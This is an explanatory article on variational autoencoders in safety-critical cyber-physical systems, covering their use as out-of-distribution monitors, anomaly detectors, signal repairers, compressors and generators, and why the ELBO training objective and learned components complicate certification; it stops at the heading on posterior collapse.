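# Variational autoencoders in safety-critical cyber-physical systems, and why their learned components are hard to certify

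## Cyber-physical systems, variational autoencoders and certification in outline

A cyber-physical system is a machine in which software senses and acts on physical processes. Driverless buses, autopilots and insulin pumps are examples, and all are safety-critical, meaning that a failure can injure or kill someone. Some of the software in these machines is now trained on data instead of written as rules by a programmer. Engineers have proposed using one kind of trained network, the variational autoencoder (VAE), in such systems. A VAE compresses sensor data into a short probabilistic code and rebuilds the data from the code. Its job is often to warn when another network receives inputs unlike those it was trained on. A machine that contains a VAE normally needs certification before it goes into service, which means that an authority accepts, on documented evidence, that the system meets its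 safety requirements. Certification methods were developed for physical parts and hand-written code.

### The control loop

In the emergency braking system of a driverless bus, a camera photographs the road ahead many times a second. A neural network, called the perception network, estimates the distance to the nearest obstacle from each photograph. A controller uses that distance and the bus's speed to compute how hard to brake. The brakes slow the bus, and the next photograph shows the road from its new position. This forms a closed loop, and control engineers call its physical part the plant. The loop matters for safety because a wrong distance changes the braking, and with it everything the camera records afterwards.

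Cai and Koutsoukos (2020), in *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, built this loop for a car in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. The car approached a stopped vehicle from about 100 metres away at 90 to 100 km/h, and the loop ran 20 times a second. They trained the perception network on 8,160 simulated images, after which its distance estimates on test images were off by 0.56 metres on average. They also trained the controller, by trial and error against a score, to stop the car 1 to 3 metres from the vehicle. In one run the car started 97.56 metres away at 96.84 km/h and stopped seven seconds later, 1.98 metres from the vehicle.

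CARLA has a precipitation setting that runs from 0 to 100, and the training images covered only values from 0 to 20. In a second run, the setting passed 20 after two seconds. The error in the estimated distance grew to almost 11 metres, the controller braked based on wrong distances, and the car hit the vehicle in front. The rain changed only the images and did not make the simulated road more slippery, so the crash was due entirely to the altered images.

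The brakes worked in that run too, and the network computed the function it had learned. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, distinguish such hazards from malfunctions, because limited performance or gaps in the specification can make a system dangerous even when every part is in working order.

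### Learned components and written code

The perception network is a learned component, a part of the software whose behaviour comes from training on data. In ordinary code, a programmer might write "if the obstacle is closer than 40 metres and the speed is above 50 km/h, brake fully", and a colleague can read that line, ask where the 40 came from and change it. The perception network in the simulated car consists of nine layers of numerical weights, with no line about vehicles or rain. People wrote the training program and chose the images, but the program set the weights that turn pixels into metres. It runs an image through the network, compares the output with the true distance, shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and moves on to more images. Cai and Koutsoukos repeated this over their whole image set 100 times.

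According to Bensalem and colleagues, one reason to use machine learning in a safety-critical application is that nobody can program the function by hand. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) notes that it is also unclear how to write down, for a large vision model, what it means for an image to contain a car. Training examples therefore replace the written functional specification that every component has in conventional design, and they are always incomplete because nobody can collect every possible input. Between the examples, safety depends on an assumption of smoothness, roughly that an input between two training examples should get an answer between theirs.

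How hard a network is to certify also depends on whether its weights change in service. The *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, from the US aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), distinguishes learned AI, which stays fixed after training, from learning AI, which continues to adapt in service. The simulated car's networks are fixed. A fixed network is easier to certify because the network that was tested is the same one that runs on the road.

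### The variational autoencoder

An ordinary autoencoder consists of two networks trained together. The encoder compresses an input, such as a camera image, into a short list of numbers, and the decoder reconstructs an approximation of the image from that list. The training images need no human labels because each image is its own target output. *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (Kingma and Welling, 2013) made the list probabilistic, and the word "variational" refers to this change.

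Write x for the image and z for the code. The code has a fixed number of entries, the latent dimensions; Cai and Koutsoukos used 1,024 of them. For each latent dimension the encoder outputs two numbers, a mean μ and a standard deviation σ (the square root of the variance). Together they describe a bell curve, or Gaussian, over the values that this entry of the code could take. Kingma and Welling's later tutorial, *An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders* (2019), has the encoder output the logarithm of σ, which guarantees a positive σ. The program then draws a random number ε from the standard Gaussian, the one with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and computes

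z = μ + σε

for each dimension. The decoder takes the resulting z and outputs a probability distribution over images, which for most purposes one can picture as a single reconstructed image with some blur around it.

Training depends on using ε to sample z. The training program has to compute how the score would change if each encoder weight shifted a little, and it can't do this directly if it draws z straight from the encoder's bell curve. When ε supplies all the randomness, z is a smooth function of μ and σ, so the program can use calculus to compute the change. Sampling also gives the decoder many slight variations of the code for each image, so neighbouring codes come to decode to similar pictures.

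Training adjusts both networks to raise a quantity called the evidence lower bound, or ELBO:

ELBO = E[log p(x|z)] − KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))

Here q(z|x) is the distribution over codes that the encoder produces for image x, p(x|z) is the distribution over images that the decoder produces for code z, and E is the average over codes drawn from q. The term E[log p(x|z)] measures reconstruction quality and is high when the decoder gives high probability to the original image. If the decoder outputs a Gaussian of fixed spread around its reconstruction, this term is, up to constants, minus the squared difference between image and reconstruction. Kingma and Welling found that one sampled code per image was enough to estimate the average if each training step used a batch of around 100 images.

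The term after the minus sign is a penalty. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, which is zero only when the two coincide. The distribution p(z) is the prior, a fixed reference that designers choose before training, usually the standard Gaussian in every dimension. With a Gaussian encoder the penalty needs no sampling, since each latent dimension contributes

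KL = ½(μ² + σ² − ln σ² − 1)

and the total is the sum over dimensions. Suppose that for some image the encoder outputs μ = 1 and σ = 1 in one dimension. The logarithm of 1 is 0, so the penalty is ½(1 + 1 − 0 − 1) = 0.5. With μ = 0 and σ = 1 it is zero, but an encoder that outputs those values for every image has told the decoder nothing through that dimension. A narrow bell curve is expensive: μ = 0 and σ = 0.1 give about 1.81.

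The two terms therefore conflict. Good reconstruction needs codes that are precise and differ from image to image, while the penalty draws every code towards the same wide bell curve around zero. Using a latent dimension raises the objective only if it improves the reconstruction term by more than it adds to the penalty. Kingma and Welling say this effect explains why surplus latent dimensions did not lead to overfitting in their experiments on handwritten digits and faces. The ELBO gets its name because it never exceeds the logarithm of the "evidence", the probability that the whole model assigns to x.

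VAEs are attractive for control loops because they produce codes quickly. Older methods ran a separate optimisation for every data point, but a VAE uses the same encoder for all inputs, so producing a code takes one pass through a network. A vehicle that photographs the road 20 times a second has time for little more than that.

### Unfamiliar inputs and the monitor

The heavy rain in the simulated braking run is an out-of-distribution (OOD) input, meaning one unlike those the component was trained on. The "distribution" is the pattern of probabilities with which different inputs appeared in training. Whether an input is OOD therefore depends on the training set. Heavy rain is familiar to a bus driver, but it was OOD for this network because the training images showed no rain heavier than light rain.

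The National Academies describe several ways this kind of mismatch can arise. The training data may omit some of the conditions the machine will meet, or come from a simulator that differs from the real world. Cases that were rare in training may also become common, as happens when a hospital with many rural patients or military veterans adopts an imaging system trained on data from a university hospital. An OOD input can easily fall inside the operational design domain, the set of roads, weather, speeds or patients for which an authority has approved the system. If the approval covers heavy rain but the training images do not, images taken in heavy rain are OOD even though the system is approved to operate in those conditions.

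A monitor is a component that watches another at run time and raises an alarm when its output should not be trusted. A VAE can act as a monitor if it is trained on the same images as the perception network. It should then reconstruct similar images well and unfamiliar ones badly, so a large reconstruction error suggests that the perception network may also do badly on that image. A false alarm, which is an alarm on a familiar input, may stop the bus unnecessarily, and too many would make the bus useless. A miss occurs when an unfamiliar input raises no alarm, and the bus drives on with a distance that may be wrong. Designers can usually reduce misses by accepting more false alarms, or the reverse, by changing the reconstruction error at which the alarm goes off.

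Cai and Koutsoukos tested their monitor on 200 simulated braking runs. The rain stayed within the trained range in 108 of them and went beyond it in 92. Each of the six monitor settings they tried produced either no false alarms or two, and none missed a run in which the rain left the range. The alarm came on average 18 to 20 frames after the rain left the trained range. That is just under a second, during which a car still travelling at 90 km/h covers more than 20 metres. The monitor also has to keep up with the control loop, which allows 50 milliseconds between frames. It needed about 37 milliseconds with ten sampled codes per image and about 75 with 20, so the two settings with 20 codes could not have kept up on their computer. These are good results for one simulator and one kind of disturbance, but the experimenters could control and measure the rain, which is seldom possible with unexpected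 disturbances in the real world.

Such an alarm indicates that the input is unfamiliar, whether or not the other component errs. In another experiment, Cai and Koutsoukos tested a network that steers a car directly from camera images, and painted black lines on the simulated road to lure the car off its path. The car crashed in 69 of 105 runs, and the monitor raised an alarm in all 105. The 36 alarms in runs without a crash were not false alarms by the definition above, because the painted road was unfamiliar in every run. Conversely, the perception network can make a bad error on a familiar image. The monitor's silence then does not technically count as a missed detection, even though the error could endanger a passenger.

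Misses are also harder to count than false alarms. Familiar inputs are plentiful, so an engineer can run the monitor on new ones and count the alarms. Measuring misses requires unfamiliar inputs. The National Academies call collecting them paradoxical, because anyone who has such inputs will usually want to train on them, which makes them familiar.

### The logic of certification

The FAA's roadmap defines safety assurance as the activities and documents that sufficiently justify the claim that the risks are acceptable. The traditional argument for that claim differs in detail between aviation, road vehicles and medicine, but its structure is much the same.

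Certification begins with identifying hazards. The bus might fail to brake for a pedestrian, or it might brake hard for a shadow and throw standing passengers to the floor. Engineers estimate how likely and how severe each hazard is, choose safeguards, and write safety requirements, for instance that the controller shall command full braking within a tenth of a second once an obstacle lies within stopping distance. They then write the code and trace each requirement to the lines that implement it and the tests that check it. Reviewers can also trace the code back to the requirements to find any code that serves none. According to an FAA research plan, current software practice relies on low-level traceability and repeatable testing.

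Tests then have to cover the code. If the braking routine has a branch for wet roads that no test has run, a coverage tool reports the gap and someone writes the missing test. Coverage does not prove the program correct, but it does show that every statement ran at least once in testing before deployment. Because each statement has a readable purpose, a reviewer can judge how well the test checks it.

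Some risk remains, and the last step is to argue that it is small enough. For physical parts this can be fairly direct, and slides from NASA (2024) give simple criteria such as breakage rates as the traditional case. Software does not wear out, so the argument for a program leans on how carefully people built it, sometimes to the point of claiming that it may contain no faults at all. For a system that acts on demand, as emergency brakes do, the international standard for electronic safety systems uses the probability of failure on demand. Bensalem and colleagues write this probability for a classification network as

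pfd = Σ 1[N(x) ≠ f(x)] · O(x)

where the sum runs over all possible inputs x. N(x) is the network's answer and f(x) the right one, the bracket counts 1 for a wrong answer and 0 otherwise, and O(x) is the probability that x turns up in service. The weighting by O(x) has large effects. Take invented numbers: brakes that fail on 1 demand in 10,000 in dry weather and on 1 in 100 in heavy rain. If heavy rain accounts for 2% of demands, the overall figure is about 3 failures in 10,000. In a wetter city, where it accounts for 10%, the same brakes fail about 11 times in 10,000.

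Engineers assemble all this into an assurance case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. In *Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Latent Space of β-VAE for Cyber-Physical Systems*, Ramakrishna, Rahiminasab and colleagues (2021) express what amounts to its main claim as S ∥ E ⊨ R, or "system S in environment E satisfies requirements R". They add that designers only ever have an approximation of E, either a simulator or recorded data, and that success in the approximation does not imply success in the real environment. This is also true for hand-written software, and it is why they want an onboard monitor. The evidence also becomes outdated, and *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes certification from a single snapshot before release as a poor fit for systems that change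 after deployment.

Learned components break the traditional argument in two places. First, they are opaque. According to the FAA roadmap, conventional assurance in aviation assumes that a designer can explain every aspect of the design, and no one can do that for the weights of a large network. Second, training produces a network that did well on its examples, but nothing in the procedure ensures that it will meet its requirements on inputs from a real street. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) lists both problems among the main challenges in its *guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, which describes them as the limits of human understanding of how a trained model behaves and the task of ensuring that the model is robust and free of unintended behaviour.

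## What variational autoencoders do in buses, aircraft and medical devices

Engineers have proposed five jobs for VAEs in safety-critical machines, including monitoring a perception network, as in the simulated braking runs. The VAE changes little from job to job. The jobs differ in which output the machine uses (the reconstruction error, the code, or the decoder's images and signals) and in what happens next.

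| Job | What goes in | What comes out | Where it sits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor | The image or signal that another network also receives | A score for how unfamiliar it is | Beside or in front of the other network |
| Anomaly detector | Recorded data from a flight, engine or patient | A list of unusual records | Usually outside the loop, with a person reading the list |
| Signal repair | A signal with gaps or noise | A complete signal | Between the sensor and whatever uses the signal |
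| Compressor | Camera images or other sensor data | A short code | Between the sensor and the controller |
| Generator | Random codes, sometimes with a description of the case wanted | Artificial images or records | In the laboratory, before release |

### Monitors

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) divides an autonomous machine into four stages. Sensors gather data, perception components interpret them, planning components choose an action, and low-level controllers carry it out. A VAE monitor usually works at the perception stage, and its alarm is useful only if it changes what a later stage does, for instance by starting an emergency stop.

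One of their examples is a detector of European traffic signs. The detector may have failed to learn a sign that was in its training images because of the training settings its developers chose. A VAE monitor trained on the same images would probably miss this failure, because the sign would not be unusual compared with those images.

Aslam, Habib and colleagues (2026), in *Connected Dependability Cage*, tested an alarm of this type on a Volkswagen ID.3 with cameras and laser scanners on its roof. In a car park, an actor lay down in the car's path. The training images included pedestrians, but none lying on the road. The monitor flagged the figure and triggered an emergency stop. The team then retrained the perception network on the recorded scene. After that, the network recognised the pedestrian and the monitor raised no alarm, which left the rest of the driving system responsible for stopping.

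This test used a real vehicle, but it was qualitative and did not count misses or false alarms. The monitor used an ordinary autoencoder and a related type of generative network rather than a VAE. The test is therefore evidence that a monitor can do this job on a moving car, but the evidence for VAEs in driving still comes mainly from simulators.

Koutsoukos's *Assurance Monitoring in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* reports a test on airport photographs from Boeing. The classifier's known classes were aeroplanes and ground vehicles, and people served as the unknown class. After training on 23,403 images, the monitor had to separate 3,249 test images of the known classes from 1,135 images of people. A VAE produced several reconstructions of each photograph, and a second network scored how far these lay from the training data. The area under the curve (AUC) was about 0.85, where 0.5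 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input scores higher than a randomly chosen familiar one, so in about 15 of 100 such pairs the photograph of a person got the lower score. The test used stored images, but in a driverless baggage tug the same error could mean driving on towards a person.

The most detailed medical study concerns wearable monitors that record an electrocardiogram (ECG), the heart's electrical signal. In *Robust Remote ECG Monitoring under Energy Constraints*, Ibrahim, Meijer and colleagues (2026) put a filter in front of the diagnostic network. The filter scores each ten-second stretch of signal, and the diagnostic network runs only if the score is low enough. The data came from a public collection of 21,799 recordings from 18,869 patients. For each of four classes of heart disease, the researchers removed that class from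 the training data, trained several kinds of filter, and checked whether recordings with the missing disease received higher scores. For noise, they used 18 long recordings that volunteers had made during daily activities.

The VAE recognised noise almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.99. For unseen diseases, its AUC was 0.78 for thickened heart muscle, 0.65 for conduction disturbances, 0.61 for changes in the ST segment and T wave of the heartbeat, and 0.58 for heart attacks, which is not much better than chance (0.5). A likely explanation for the gap is that noise spoils the whole waveform, whereas a heart attack may alter only a small part of each beat and leave the rest easy to reconstruct. All of these figures are slightly optimistic because the researchers used the test data to choose the best of many configurations.

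The probabilistic code did not help here either, as an ordinary autoencoder scored as well as the VAE or slightly better in all five tests. Deep support vector data description (Deep SVDD) clearly beat the VAE on three of the four diseases. This method maps familiar inputs close to a fixed point and scores a new input by its distance from that point. An earlier study from the same project, *Enhancing ECG Classification Robustness with Lightweight Unsupervised Anomaly Detection Filters* (2025), had also found that Deep SVDD offered the best balance of accuracy and size among six methods, including VAEs, when each network was limited to 512,000 weights.

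Energy use is a better argument for the VAE. Every VAE version that Ibrahim and colleagues plotted for an ordinary microcontroller processor needed less than 10 millijoules per score, which averages under one milliwatt at one score every ten seconds. Even this is not negligible, since one published ECG patch runs on one milliwatt in total. The researchers measured energy and speed on the chip, but computed accuracy on a PC and assumed the chip would produce the same results.

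An ECG filter's errors affect a patient's diagnosis rather than the movement of a machine. If the filter lets through a recording of a disease for which the diagnostic network has no category, the network may report another disease or a healthy heart, delaying treatment. If the filter wrongly rejects a recording, the patient gets no diagnosis from it. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that a rejected recording may still be clinically relevant, which is a reason to send it to a doctor instead of deleting it.

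### Anomalies in recorded data

Airliners carry recorders that store hundreds of readings throughout a flight, and airlines search these for risky habits or developing faults. In *Improving Variational Autoencoder using Random Fourier Transformation* (2026), Akbari Asanjan, Memarzadeh and colleagues at NASA applied a VAE to 16,000 real approaches by commercial aircraft. For each flight they used 160 seconds of data from around the moment the aircraft descended through 1,000 feet. The data included ten series, such as position, speed, orientation and control-surface settings, each recorded about once a second. They trained the network to reproduce normal approaches and counted a large reconstruction error as an anomaly. They could check the results because specialists had labelled three kinds of anomaly.

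Recall is the share of real anomalies that a detector finds, and precision is the share of its alarms that are correct. Averaged over ten training runs, the VAE had the following results:

| Anomaly | Recall | Precision | Recall with the added layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaps extended late | 59% | 62% | 78% |
| Deviation from the flight path | 12% | 41% | 31% |
| Abnormal speed | 5% | 51% | 7% |

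The VAE missed about 95 out of 100 approaches at an abnormal speed. The researchers attribute part of the weakness to neural networks' general tendency to learn slow trends first and rapid changes later or not at all. They added a layer that turns the ten series into 64 sine and cosine features of random frequencies before the data enter the encoder. As the last column shows, this helped a good deal with flaps and flight path but hardly at all with speed.

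In this study, unlike the ECG one, the VAE beat the ordinary autoencoder, though only by six points of recall for flaps and about one point or less for the other anomalies. With the added layer, the ordinary autoencoder found 85% of the late flaps, more than the VAE did. These two studies give a certifier little reason to accept the complication of a random code for the sake of better detection.

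All of this analysis took place after the flights had landed. A false alarm takes up some of an analyst's time. If the model misses an unsafe pattern, crews may go on flying approaches at the wrong speed, and the first physical consequence could be a hard landing or a runway overrun months later.

Engine studies are often even further from real operation. *Aero-engines Anomaly Detection using an Unsupervised Fisher Autoencoder* (2025) compares a standard VAE with a variant that measures the distance between distributions differently during training. The variant separated normal from abnormal data more clearly, but the data came from NASA's simulations of jet engines running until they fail. In a real aircraft, a missed fault could leave a worn part in service, and a false alarm could ground the aircraft for an unnecessary inspection.

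Hospitals have similar records. The review *Applications of generative artificial intelligence in outcome prediction in intensive care medicine* describes a group that used VAE codes to pick out rare events in intensive-care data and predict septic shock, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The VAE had no labels, but its AUC of 0.82 was about the same as that of a network trained on labelled cases. The VAE seems more useful here than on flight data, since labels for rare medical events are scarce and the output only prompts a doctor, who might then prescribe antibiotics.

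### Missing and noisy signals

Loose electrodes and dropped radio links leave gaps in a signal, and the software that processes the signal often needs it to be continuous. A VAE can fill the gaps because it has learned what complete signals look like. *AI based ECG data recovery and cardiovascular diseases classification (CEDRC-network)* uses one to restore missing stretches of a 12-lead ECG before another network classifies the disease. Its test cases are recordings with randomly chosen segments deleted.

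Deleting data at random makes the task easier than it would be on a patient. An electrode is more likely to come loose when someone runs or falls, which may also be when the heart behaves unusually. The decoder fills a gap with whatever usually appears there in the training data. If the heart paused for three seconds during the gap, the VAE would most likely fill the pause with ordinary beats, and the classifier could not distinguish them from recorded ones.

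*Hybrid deep learning-enabled framework for enhancing security, data integrity, and operational performance* compares VAE repair with two standard statistical methods on ECG, pulse and temperature signals from networked hospital sensors. It measures repair quality by root mean square error, the typical distance between the repaired value and the true one. A method can do well on this measure even if it gets the few dangerous heartbeats wrong, as long as it gets thousands of normal ones right. In anomaly detection, the VAE alone scored 81.2% on a measure that combines precision and recall, while the other two parts of the system together scored 85.4%. Adding the VAE to them raised the score to 89.7%.

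Both medical studies used stored data, and in both the repaired signal went to diagnostic software. Repairing a signal this way would be much more dangerous in an artificial pancreas. *Detection of Deployment Operational Deviations for Safety and Security* (2026) describes this device as a glucose sensor under the skin, an algorithm that calculates how much insulin the patient needs, and a pump that delivers it. If the sensor signal failed for half an hour while the patient's glucose was falling, a VAE might fill the gap with a typical, steady curve. The algorithm would then keep instructing the pump to deliver insulin, and the patient could lose consciousness.

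### Codes and world models for controllers

A controller that works directly on camera images has to handle tens of thousands of numbers at every step. A VAE can reduce each image to a short code, which the controller uses instead. Engineers often combine the VAE with a world model, a network that predicts how the situation will change. *ReSim* (2025) uses a definition from the Dreamer series of world models, in which the network takes past states or observations and the controller's actions as input. It outputs the next state, which may itself be a code, and an estimate of the reward, the score that the controller is trained to increase. Engineers can then train the controller on predictions, so that its mistakes during this training harm nobody.

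*Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) distinguishes training a controller inside a world model from using the world model as a general simulator for tests and artificial data. Once on the road, the trained controller responds to current observations and no longer needs the world model's predictions. But a controller that learned to act on a VAE's codes still needs the encoder, which then runs in the vehicle between the camera and the brakes.

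An error in that position is serious. If the code leaves out a cyclist, the controller plans for an empty road, and no later component that relies on the code can recover the cyclist. Such an omission could easily happen, because the reconstruction term usually sums errors over all pixels. A distant cyclist 6 pixels wide and 12 tall fills about 0.2% of a 128-by-256-pixel image, so replacing the cyclist with plain asphalt increases the total error very little. Koutsoukos likewise notes that VAEs have difficulty with fine detail.

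Most work on world models has stayed in simulated games or controlled robot settings. According to *ReSim*, this is because a world model needs a great deal of exploration to learn from, and nobody can collect a wide variety of dangerous manoeuvres on real roads.

The best-documented exception comes from comma.ai, the company behind openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system that owners can use in many production cars. *Learning to Drive from a World Model* (Goff, Hogan and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company trained openpilot's steering network in a learned simulator that contains a VAE. They used a simulator because a network that only imitates recordings of human drivers is never trained on the results of its own small mistakes, which add up. A network they trained by imitation alone found a good position in the lane in only 5 of 24 simulated tests.

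In their simulator, the VAE's encoder compresses each camera image from 128 by 256 pixels to a code of 2,048 numbers, about a forty-eighth of the original size. A second network predicts the next code from the car's movement and the codes of the past two seconds, and the decoder can turn the predicted code back into an image. The steering network chooses an action, a mathematical model of the car calculates where that action would take it, and the cycle repeats five times per simulated second. The simulator also uses one second of what really happened later in the recording to work out how a human driver would get back on course, and the steering network learns to copy that correction. The world model learned from up to 400,000 one-minute recordings of real driving. The VAE came ready-made from the image generator Stable Diffusion, so a certifier would have to find out what data other people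 had trained it on.

To measure what the VAE's compression loses, Goff and colleagues had another network estimate the car's motion from original video and from video that had passed through the VAE. Its average error in forward speed rose from 0.46 to 0.59 metres per second, while its error in the sideways position of the lane lines stayed at about 16 centimetres. The loss affects speed much more than steering, and in openpilot the trained network only steers, while a conventional cruise control with radar handles speed. The simulator also had a flaw in steering. When the researchers commanded a sideways shift of half a metre, the simulated car moved less than that.

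The steering network trained in this simulator passed all 24 lane-position tests and 19 of 20 lane-change tests. A group of 500 users then drove with it on real roads, in a product that requires the driver to supervise at all times. Over about two months, they made 40,026 trips and had it switched on for 52% of the distance. These figures measure how much people used the system, not how safe it was.

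The car carries the steering network, though, not the VAE. The steering network works from camera images. During training, random noise limits what its image-processing part can pass on to about 700 bits, to stop the network from exploiting flaws in the simulator. This noisy bottleneck resembles a VAE's sampled code, but the network has no decoder that rebuilds the image. An error in the VAE can therefore affect the car's steering only if it caused the steering network to learn incorrect behavior during training.

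In medicine, a VAE could give a dosing algorithm a compact description of the patient. *Interpretable Mechanistic Representations for Meal-level Glycemic Control in the Wild* (2023) combines a VAE with equations for how the body handles glucose and fits it to glucose readings and meal diaries, so that the codes stand for physiological quantities such as the glucose level between meals. The equations alone failed when people reported a meal late or left out its carbohydrates. Some of the quantities remain ambiguous. Without measurements of the patients' insulin, the data determine only the product of two insulin parameters, not their separate values. The analysis was offline, with no pump attached. In a closed loop, an algorithm that underestimated how strongly a patient responds to insulin would deliver too much of it.

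### Generated test cases

A program generates an artificial example by drawing a random code from the prior and running the decoder on it, without an input image. A conditional VAE also takes a description of the desired case. The review *Generative artificial intelligence in diabetes healthcare* describes one that generates artificial diabetes data matching given patient features. Developers could use such data to test a dosing algorithm on many more patients than they could recruit.

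A VAE learns to produce data similar to its training data, but safety tests need rare cases. A VAE trained on the light-rain images from the braking experiment would mostly generate light rain and rarely the heavy rain that caused the crash.

In aviation, *TailBooster* (2026) aims to create flight records with extreme values. It uses an ordinary autoencoder, a network very similar to a VAE, which is meant to remove records that no real flight could produce, such as a long route with a very short time in the air. The autoencoder learns from real records how such quantities are related, then discards any artificial record whose reconstruction error is above the level that 99% of real records stay below. The same rule would discard the 1% of real flights with the highest errors, and some of those may be the ones worth testing. This work prepares data and involves no aircraft. The harm from a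 bad generator comes later, when a machine goes into service with a fault that the tests never triggered.

### Evidence of use in products

A search of arXiv and PubMed found no certified vehicle, aircraft or medical device containing a VAE. The search did not cover the product lists of the US Food and Drug Administration or EASA, so such a product may exist. The closest example in the published work is openpilot, but its VAE runs on the developers' computers.

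Xu, Banerjee and colleagues (2025) write in *Support Is All You Need for Certified VAE Training* that VAEs are already deployed in safety-critical applications. Their detailed example is a VAE that estimates how a radio channel distorts a signal, for use in mobile and Wi-Fi networks. In a testbed with real equipment, it improved the signal-to-noise ratio by more than 10 decibels. A poor radio link can affect safety, but less directly than a faulty brake or pump.

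*Privacy-Preserving Federated Autoencoder for ECG Anomaly Detection on Edge Devices* (2026) reports that little research covers heart-monitor detectors that protect patients' data, fit on small computers and still detect enough anomalies, all on real hardware. Engineers shrink a network by rounding its weights to 8 bits, but the paper notes that nobody had validated how this affects ECG reconstruction on a common family of processors. The effect matters more than usual for an autoencoder because the alarm depends on small differences in reconstruction error.

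### From an error to the actuator

An authority will want more evidence for a component the more directly its errors can reach an actuator, the part that acts on the physical world. The compressor will need the most evidence because the controller has no other description of the situation, so a wrong code leads to a wrong command within one control cycle.

Signal repair ranks next if its output feeds a controller. The path is just as short, but the VAE affects the controller only while readings are missing, and the software can flag the values the VAE filled in. For example, an insulin pump could deliver only a low fixed dose during a gap. If the repaired signal goes to a doctor instead, signal repair ranks near the bottom.

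I would put the monitor third, although its false alarms alone would rank higher.

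## What training optimises and what it leaves unguaranteed

Training produces a fixed set of weights by raising one number, the average ELBO over a set of recordings. A certifier has to judge how much a high ELBO implies about how a machine will behave on a real road or with a real patient. It implies less than one might hope, partly because of the data.

### The training data

Developers cannot train a network on the environment itself, so they train it on a collection of examples. Rain heavier than in the training images caused the crash in the simulated braking run, and Ramakrishna and colleagues saw a similar crash with a network that steers a simulated car. In another of their runs, the network steered accurately for ten seconds, then incorrectly once the brightness jumped beyond the trained range.

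Ordinary testing would not have exposed either fault. Developers usually test on a held-back part of their data, and test images from the training scenes contain no heavy rain either. This kind of testing assumes that training, test and operational data all come independently from the same distribution, which Hodge and colleagues call the closed-world assumption. Under that assumption, a held-out test supports a claim about average performance on future data from the training distribution, but not about performance on other data. Statistical bounds can make the supported claim precise.

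Some of those other data lie inside the operational design domain. In Hodge and colleagues' traffic-sign example, a rare European sign may appear in too few training images for the network to learn it. The inputs can also drift for ordinary reasons, such as a sensor mounting that comes loose and vibrates, or a software module that supplies temperatures in Celsius to one designed for Fahrenheit.

### The gap between the ELBO and the likelihood

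Suppose the data were perfect. Training would still raise a substitute for the quantity of interest, which is log p(x), the logarithm of the probability that the whole model assigns to an image x. The distance between the two follows from a few lines of algebra. By the definition of conditional probability, p(x, z) = p(x) · p(z|x), where p(z|x) is the true posterior, the distribution over codes that could have produced x given the decoder and the prior. In logarithms, for any code z,

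log p(x) = log p(x, z) − log p(z|x)

Subtracting log q(z|x) from the first term and adding it back to the second gives

log p(x) = log [p(x, z) / q(z|x)] + log [q(z|x) / p(z|x)]

Now average both sides over codes drawn from the encoder's distribution q(z|x). The left side contains no z and stays as it is. Since p(x, z) = p(x|z) · p(z), the first average on the right equals E[log p(x|z)] − KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)), which is the ELBO. The second average is a KL divergence by definition. Hence

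log p(x) = ELBO + KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z|x))

The ELBO is a lower bound on log p(x) because the gap between them is a KL divergence, which is never negative. This divergence measures how far the encoder's Gaussian distribution is from the true posterior. Nobody can compute it directly, because the true posterior depends on p(x), and computing p(x) requires integrating over every possible code.

Training therefore measures only the ELBO, which equals log p(x) minus the gap, and both of those are unknown. If the ELBO rises by 5, log p(x) may have risen by 5, the gap may have shrunk by 5, or log p(x) may have risen by 8 while the gap grew by 3. If the decoder were frozen, log p(x) would be constant and any rise in the ELBO would mean the gap had shrunk by the same amount. *Detecting Out-of-distribution Samples via Variational Auto-encoder with Reliable Uncertainty Estimation* (Ran, Xu and colleagues,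 2020) treats log p(x) as constant in its derivation. But normal training changes the decoder at every step, and even with a frozen decoder the size of the remaining gap would be unknown.

In *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders*, Cremer, Li and Duvenaud (2018) estimated the gap using sampling methods too slow for a control loop. They trained two VAEs on a simplified version of CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32-by-32-pixel photographs of animals and vehicles. One encoder produced the usual Gaussians, and the other produced a more flexible family of distributions. The figures are in nats, the unit of natural logarithms.

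| | Gaussian encoder | Flexible encoder |
|---|---|---|
| ELBO | −869.12 | −864.28 |
| Estimated log p(x) | −816.90 | −820.56 |
| Gap | 52.22 | 43.72 |

Of the two VAEs, the one with the better ELBO has the worse estimated likelihood, so an engineer who chose by ELBO would choose the worse model of the data. The figures come from only 100 training images, and the estimates of log p(x) are themselves lower bounds. However, in a check on simulated data, their error was about 1 nat, which is less than the difference of almost 4 nats between the two models.

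The gap would not harm a monitor if it were the same for every image, because the alarm threshold could be adjusted to offset it. However, Cremer and colleagues' plots for handwritten digits show that the fit varies from image to image, and training does nothing to keep the gap small on unfamiliar images.

Much of the gap comes from using one encoder for all images, which spreads, or amortises, the cost of finding codes. Cremer and colleagues also searched for the best code distribution for each image separately and split the gap into two parts:

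gap = [log p(x) − ELBO\*] + [ELBO\* − ELBO]

ELBO\* is the ELBO obtained with the best distribution in the chosen family for that image. The first bracket is the approximation gap, which remains because even the best Gaussian may have the wrong shape. The second is the amortisation gap, which arises because the encoder does not output the best Gaussian. For the Gaussian encoder, the approximation gap was 14.75 nats and the amortisation gap 37.47 on the photographs, compared with 1.43 and 1.34 on handwritten digits. The shared encoder therefore loosened the bound most on the harder images.

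A larger encoder narrows the amortisation gap somewhat, from 4.22 to 3.09 nats in a test on small pictures of clothing. But *Amortized Inference Regularization* (2018) argues that an encoder with too much capacity makes the VAE generalise worse to new data, and recommends limiting that capacity. A developer has to find the right size by experimenting on familiar data.

### Posterior collapse

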